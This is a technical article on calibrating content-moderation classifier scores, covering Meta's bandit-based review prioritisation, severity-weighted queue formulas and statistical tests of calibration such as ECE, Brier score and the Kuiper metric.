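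It sorted each detector's scores into bins and multiplied the scores in a bin by a constant β, which makes the rescaling piecewise linear. Meta estimated β from reviewed posts:

β = Σ x·y / Σ x²

Here x is the score and y is the severity of the violation, or 0 if there was none. If three reviewed posts all scored 0.8 and had severities of 10, 5 and 0, β is 12 / 1.92 = 6.25. The rescaled score is 6.25 × 0.8 = 5, which is the posts' average severity. A post's predicted severity was its highest rescaled score from any detector.

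Meta only learned a post's severity if someone reviewed it, so the system needed a reason to try detectors with few labels. It added a bonus to each β, producing an *upper confidence bound*, a deliberately optimistic estimate. The bonus is

σ × √( ln(1/δ) / Σ x² ),

where σ measures how much severities vary around the prediction and δ sets how optimistic the estimate is. With four times as many similar labels, the bonus halves. A new detector therefore starts with a large bonus, gets some of its posts reviewed, and soon rises or falls on its results. Statisticians call this kind of method a *bandit*, after the gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts.

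Violations changed quickly, so the system reduced each label's weight by a fixed fraction every hour and discarded labels beyond a certain age. It updated its estimates every five minutes. After the final of the 2021 European football championship, people posted racist abuse of Black players using emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Meta quickly wrote a detector for those emojis in posts about football, and the system learned how useful that detector was without anyone retraining the other detectors.

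Meta judged the system by *integrity value*, which for each post is

(predicted future views + constant) × severity.

Reviewers first took the posts whose integrity value was changing fastest. In a test from 9 to 20 August 2021, Meta compared about 964,000 reviews under the new system with 1.18 million under WPIE. With the same reviewer capacity, integrity value rose by 13% (95% interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that WPIE would have needed 780,000 more hours of review a year to match that gain. Their estimate is as uncertain as the 13%, and the true gain could have been close to zero.

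The paper calls its rescaling calibration, but the output is an expected severity, not a probability. A value of 5 could mean a 50% chance of a violation with severity 10 or a 5% chance of one with severity 100. A service can use these values to order a queue, but it can't apply a 5% probability threshold for blocking or add the values up to count violations.

Taking the maximum also overstates risk more as detectors are added, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high by chance. If a post's true expected severity is 1 for each of 20 detectors, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum averages about 1.9. The optimism bonus raises it further. But with the maximum, Meta could add a detector without refitting a joint model, and staff could see which detector had sent a post to review.

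The labels from such a system are hard to reuse for calibration because the bandit explores by ranking uncertain posts higher, not by drawing posts at random with a known probability. A post either ranks high enough for review or doesn't, so there may be no usable review propensity to weight by. A service that copies the design should separately audit a random sample of posts.

The latest dated account of the system is a March 2023 talk in which Deeksha Sinha, who wrote the paper with Avadhanula and colleagues, still described it in the present tense. MCGrad, which shares two authors with the bandit paper, is Meta's closest later work on calibration, but Tax and colleagues don't say whether it has any role in the review queue.

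### From several harms to one priority

A service usually estimates several probabilities for each message, one for each kind of harm, but a reviewer can only open one message at a time. Meta has long ranked posts by a mix of factors. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) lists virality, severity of harm and likelihood of violation, and Meta gives the same three on its transparency site. With calibrated probabilities, a service can combine them openly:

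priority = (predicted views + constant) × Σ wₖ·pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of harm k and wₖ is its severity weight.

Suppose one message has a 60% chance of being spam, with a weight of 1, and is expected to get 5,000 views. Another has a 5% chance of being a credible threat, with a weight of 100, and is expected to get 50 views. Without the constant, the spam comes first, with 3,000 points against 250. With a constant of 1,000 added to the views, the threat comes first, with 5,250 points against 3,600. If the threat's weight were 50, the spam would come first even with the constant.

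Review labels show how often messages with a certain score are threats, but they can't determine whether one threat should count as much as 50 pieces of spam or 100. A weight of 100 means that, at equal reach, the service would rather catch one threat than 99 pieces of spam. The people responsible for the policy should choose the weight and write it down, because it is a value judgment. The constant is also a judgment, because it sets how much it is worth to remove something that almost nobody will see. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) names posts related to terrorism and suicide among the most important cases, but gives no numbers.

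Policy staff may find it easier to choose between concrete cases than to pick weights. An analyst can show them the top 500 messages under two sets of weights and ask which list they would rather send for review. If doubling a weight barely changes the list, they don't need to debate that weight.

The formula also assumes that the severities of different harms can be added. If a message has a 50% chance of being hate speech, with a weight of 10, and a 50% chance of being a threat, with a weight of 20, the formula gives an expected severity of 15. If the two always occur together and the service cares only about the worse one, the expected severity is 10, and calculating this requires a joint model of the two harms.

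The weights are easier to change if they are kept out of the calibration maps. Meta's system learned severities directly, so changing the severity of a type of violation would mean estimating β again from relabelled severities. If the maps contain only probabilities, policy staff can change a weight and the queue can update the same day, with no new reviews.

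## How can one test whether the probabilities deserve trust?

Errors in the probabilities carry over into a queue that multiplies them by severity weights, so the service should test each map on labels not used to fit it. Those labels have to include the audit sample, because a map fitted to the flagged log can pass a test on held-out messages from that log and still be wrong.

The test labels should also come from later dates than the fitting labels. Suppose the violation rate rises steadily from 1% in January to 2% in June. A map fitted to a random half of the labels from those months predicts about 1.5% on average, which matches the other half, but the rate in July is above 2%.

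### Predicted and observed totals

The quickest check compares the number of violations the map predicts with the number estimated from reviews. In July, the chat service handles 500,000 messages. Detector A flags 5,000 of them, and 2,000 turn out to be violations. Reviewers audit 1% of the other 495,000 and find 30 violations, each of which represents 100. The estimated total is 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000, with a standard error of about 100 × √30 ≈ 550. If the probabilities of all 500,000 messages add up to 7,000, the map overstates the total by 40%, which is too much for chance to explain.

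The weights are essential to this test. Reviewers found violations in 2,030 of 9,950 messages, or 20%. An analyst who compared that unweighted rate with the map's average of 1.4% would wrongly conclude that the map was far too low.

The crash-report study, *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, found that its model overstated how often the answer was positive by about 80%. The model's average probability was 4.8%, but only 2.7% of the weighted human labels were positive. The model never returned a probability below 1%, so its average was bound to be too high for any fact rarer than 1%.

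### Calibration intercept and slope

A correct total can hide errors that cancel, such as high probabilities that are too high and low ones that are too low. To find these, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the verdicts on the stated log-odds:

log-odds of a violation = a + b × log-odds(p)

A calibrated map has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. Analysts often estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, in which case −0.7 means the true odds are half the stated odds. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a stated 1% is really 9%, and a stated 90% is 75%.

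*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart disease model with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 at a hospital in Innsbruck. Its risk estimates were too high and too extreme, even though the disease was more common there (44% of patients) than where researchers had built the model (31%). The crash-report model's probabilities were not extreme enough, with a slope of 1.63 and an intercept of −0.82. On its fitted line, a stated 50% corresponds to 31% and a stated 90% to 94%.

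This regression is the same calculation as Platt scaling on log-odds, so testing a Platt map on the labels used to fit it gives an intercept of almost exactly 0 and a slope of almost exactly 1. On new labels, the estimates can be imprecise. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives the standard error of the intercept, with the slope fixed at 1, as 1/√Σp(1 − p). For a random sample with low probabilities and 50 violations, that is about 0.14, so the true odds could easily be a third higher or a quarter lower than estimated.

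Recalibration can make calibration worse, so the analyst should also run every check on the uncalibrated probabilities, where they exist. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) tested three calibration methods on nine credit datasets and found that they could raise the calibration error of models that were already well calibrated. Cavus attributes this to fitting noise in small calibration sets. In the crash-report study, giving each fact its own Platt map lowered the error for 10 of 11 facts but slightly raised it for vehicle defects.

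### A reliability diagram with intervals

Van Calster and colleagues warn that a good intercept and slope don't guarantee that the probabilities are right across the whole range. A *reliability diagram* shows where they are wrong. The analyst sorts the test items into bins by stated probability, then plots the observed share of violations in each bin against the bin's average probability, with an interval around each point. Points on the diagonal are calibrated. Logarithmic axes help because most messages have probabilities below 1% and would otherwise be crowded into one corner.

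With audit data, each point is the weighted share of violations, Σwy / Σw. *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) describes a way to choose bins with roughly equal effective sample sizes, which makes the intervals similar in width. Adding bin edges at the service's decision thresholds is also sensible.

The analyst can compute the intervals by resampling the test data, as for the weighted maps. If one account or conversation supplied many messages, the analyst should resample whole accounts or conversations. The crash-report study resampled whole reports because one report could supply up to 16 judgments.

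The number of random labels needed to check a bin with probability p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Confirming a 1% bin to within half a percentage point therefore takes about 1,500 labels. The table gives the number for other bins.

| Stated probability | Labels to get within half its value | Labels to get within a tenth of its value |
|---|---|---|
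| 0.1% | 15,400 | 380,000 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 38,000 |
| 5% | 290 | 7,300 |
| 20% | 60 | 1,500 |

The 1,500 labels contain only about 15 violations, so the formula is approximate. An exact interval for 15 violations in 1,500 runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%. All the labels must come from the bin itself. If 2% of traffic falls in a bin, a uniform audit would need 75,000 reviews to get 1,500 from it, so sampling each bin separately takes far fewer reviews. Uneven weights within a bin increase the number of labels needed. In the crash-report study, 2,416 weighted judgments were as informative as about 1,265 equally weighted ones.

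Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for estimating a whole calibration curve. A team with fewer violations can reasonably estimate only the intercept and slope. Van Calster and colleagues also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common medical check that also groups cases by risk, because it has little statistical power and its p-value doesn't indicate the kind or size of the error.

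### Log-loss and the Brier score

Log-loss and the Brier score each give a single number for comparing two maps on the same test data. The Brier score also splits into three parts:

Brier = Σ (Wₖ / W)(p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)² − Σ (Wₖ / W)(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Here Wₖ is the total weight of the items in bin k, and W is the sum over all bins. The average probability in the bin is p̄ₖ, the observed share is ȳₖ, and ȳ is the overall base rate. The first part is calibration error, the second measures discrimination, so a larger value is better, and the third depends only on the base rate. The split is exact if all items in a bin have the same probability.

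In the original ECE example, 900 of the 1,000 messages score 0.05 and 2% of them are violations, while the other 100 score 0.90 and 60% are violations. The Brier score is 0.0098 − 0.0303 + 0.0719 = 0.0514. A perfect calibration map would remove the calibration part, 0.0098, and leave 0.0416. Any further improvement would have to come from a detector that separates violations better. The high bin contributes 92% of the calibration part but only 53% of the ECE, because squaring gives large gaps more influence.

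A Brier score means little without a baseline when violations are rare, because even giving every item the base rate produces a low score. The crash-report model scored 0.0045, about 83% below the 0.026 that this baseline would have scored.

Log-loss detects errors in small probabilities better than the Brier score does. If a map gives 0.1% to messages of which 1% are violations, the Brier score on those messages is only 0.8% worse than with the correct probability, while the log-loss is 25% worse. Such errors matter to a service that uses the map to estimate how many violations it lets through.

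### Why ECE misleads

ECE is biased upwards in small samples because chance gaps in different bins can't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated map gives every message 1% and is tested in bins of 100 messages, most bins will contain zero, one or two violations, and the average gap will be about 0.7 percentage points. With 10,000 messages per bin, it falls to 0.08 points. The bias can also differ between models, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out, so the model with the lower ECE may not be the better calibrated one.

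The bins can also hide errors. If half the messages in a bin have a probability of 1%, half have 5%, and 3% of each half are violations, the gap is zero. Putting the two halves in separate bins gives an ECE of two percentage points from the same data.

For moderation, the most serious problem is the one in the original ECE example, where the many harmless messages hid a large error among the few that the service might block. The problem is worse in live traffic. Suppose a map gives a probability of 25% to a group of messages that makes up 0.5% of traffic. If 5% of the group are violations, the 20-point error adds only 0.001 to the ECE.

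Better estimators can't fully solve this. If every message has a slightly different probability, each stated value has at most one label, and no amount of data can rule out a true rate that jumps up and down between neighbouring values. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states the resulting theorem that no estimator of ECE is reliable for every possible distribution.

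Analysts can make assumptions about the true curve, such as that it is smooth, but guarantees still require many labels. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) developed a method at Spotify, described in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, that makes the curve smooth by adding a little noise to the scores. The method still needs about 10 million labels to certify the calibration error to within one or two percentage points. Ordinary ECE did very well in three of their four artificial tests, but in the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added.

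### Alternatives to ECE

**Equal-mass bins** each contain the same number of items. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that they give consistently less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins. When violations are rare, though, the top bin covers too wide a range, as it does in histogram binning.

**Debiased estimates** subtract the gap expected from chance alone. The result can be slightly negative, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends this version for significance tests because tests using the ordinary estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

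**Cross-validated estimates** fit a correction on part of the test data and measure the calibration error on the rest. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 estimators on tasks with a known true error. Most of those that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the cross-validated ones did so in 13% to 34%. However, the same-data estimators were better at ranking models by calibration error in yes-or-no tasks.

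Chatterjee and Barber propose **rankECE**, which needs no bins. The analyst sorts the items by probability, subtracts each item's probability p from its label Y, multiplies each difference by its neighbour's and averages the products. If the map is calibrated, the products average zero. If its probabilities are all ten percentage points too high, they average about 0.01. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared error. But rankECE is a weak test for small probabilities. If a map gives 2% where the true rate is 1%, rankECE needs roughly 40,000 randomly sampled labels to distinguish the error from noise, while comparing totals needs about 400.

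**Smooth calibration error** replaces bins with gradual weights, so small changes in the predictions barely affect the result. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a version that averages over a distance of about 0.05. That would be too coarse for the chat service, because it blends messages at 1% with messages at the 5% blocking threshold.

A map with a low smooth error can also still lead to bad decisions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that can be adapted to moderation. Three-quarters of a set of messages are violations, and the map gives 0.749 to every violation and 0.751 to every harmless message. These probabilities are within 0.001 of a perfectly calibrated 0.75, but a service that blocks messages at 0.75 or above would block only the harmless ones. *Testable and Actionable Calibration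 for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that the guaranteed limit on the loss from decisions scales with the square root of the smooth error, so an error of 0.01 only guarantees that the loss is at most on the order of 0.1.

Rossellini and colleagues propose **cutoff calibration error** instead. For every possible range of probabilities, it adds up Y − p over the items in that range and divides by the total number of items. The error is the largest absolute value across all ranges. They prove that if this error is small, no rescaling that keeps the order of the probabilities would improve threshold decisions by much. It is probably the most useful of these measures for a service that blocks or reviews everything above a threshold.

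One should compare the result with what chance would produce. For example, suppose 200 messages in a random sample of 10,000 have a probability of 0.20. The map predicts 40 violations among them, but reviewers find 15. The gap adds only 0.0025 to the ECE, and it could produce a cutoff error of the same size. If the map were right, however, the number of violations would have a standard deviation of about 6, so a shortfall of 25 is strong evidence that the map is wrong.

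Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, use essentially the same measure at Meta, where they call it the Kuiper metric. It accepts audit weights, and they give the noise level as

σ = √( Σ w²p(1 − p) ) / Σ w

For a perfectly calibrated map, the metric averages at most about 1.6σ. In predictions of which Californian households owned a tablet computer, isotonic regression reduced the metric from 0.041 to 0.014. The first value is about 2.5 times the average for a perfect map, and the second is about what chance alone would produce with a perfect map.

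### Comparing detectors, harms and languages

A single queue also requires messages with the same stated probability to be equally likely to be violations, whichever detector scored them. To check this at 0.20, reviewers can judge 400 random messages that A's map places near 0.20 and 400 that B's map places there, without knowing which detector scored each message. If 23% of A's messages and 15% of B's are violations, the difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 13. The queue is then ranking B's messages too high compared with A's.

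A wide bin can create a false difference between groups. Between 0.15 and 0.25, A's messages might average 0.17 and B's 0.23, so their violation rates would differ by six points even if both maps were perfect. Comparing the averages of Y − p avoids this. *A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* (Tygert, 2021) avoids bins altogether. Its method sorts both groups together by score, compares neighbouring blocks from the two groups, and plots the running total of the differences. A long, steep stretch shows where one group is riskier. In an artificial test with sudden jumps at high scores, the running total showed the jumps clearly, while a diagram with 10 bins smoothed them away and one with 50 was too noisy at low scores.

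The same test works for harm types and languages, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Three detectors, five harms and ten languages make 150 groups, and seven or eight of them would fail a test at 95% confidence by chance. Guy and colleagues divide each group's Kuiper metric by its noise level and report the worst group. Without this scaling, the worst group is usually a tiny one with a few unlucky labels. In the data on Californian households, the unscaled metric rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after calibration, while the scaled metric fell from 0.057 to 0.017.

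Scaling also gives small groups less influence, so a serious error in a rare language may not show up until the larger errors are gone. If a language matters to the service despite being rare, it needs its own test with enough labels.

### Does calibration find more harm?

Two models can rank people equally well and still lead to very different decisions. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of heart disease risk with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the second would select 206 because it overestimated the risk.

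For automatic blocking, the relevant measure is the share of blocked messages that are violations. An overall error rate doesn't help, because a system that blocks nothing has an error rate of only 1% if 1% of messages are violations. The crash-report study calculated what share of the model's flags people would have to read for 90% of the unread flags to be correct. It chose each threshold on half of the reports and tested it on the other half. People would have to read about 1% of the flags for all facts together, but 72% of those for wrong-way driving. A service that tested only its overall precision could similarly miss low precision for one type of harm.

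For the review queue, the service should compare how much harm reviewers find per hour under the raw and calibrated rankings. It could randomly assign reviewers to the two queues, but most messages may appear in both. If each ranking selects 6,000 messages and they share 4,500, the service only needs to estimate what reviewers would find in the 1,500 unique to each. If reviewers judge a random 400 from each unique set and find violations in 12% of the raw sample and 24% of the calibrated one, the calibrated ranking would find about 180 more violations, with a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 260. Weighting violations by severity makes the result noisier if a few serious cases dominate, as Meta's wide interval after roughly a million reviews on each side suggests.

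Differences in review time can reverse the result. If 16% of the shared messages are violations, reviewers find 900 violations in the raw queue and 1,080 in the calibrated queue. At one minute per message, the raw queue takes 100 hours and yields 9.0 violations an hour. But if the messages unique to the calibrated queue take two minutes each, perhaps because they are long conversations, that queue takes 125 hours and yields only 8.6 an hour. The service could then divide each message's priority by its expected review time and run the comparison again.
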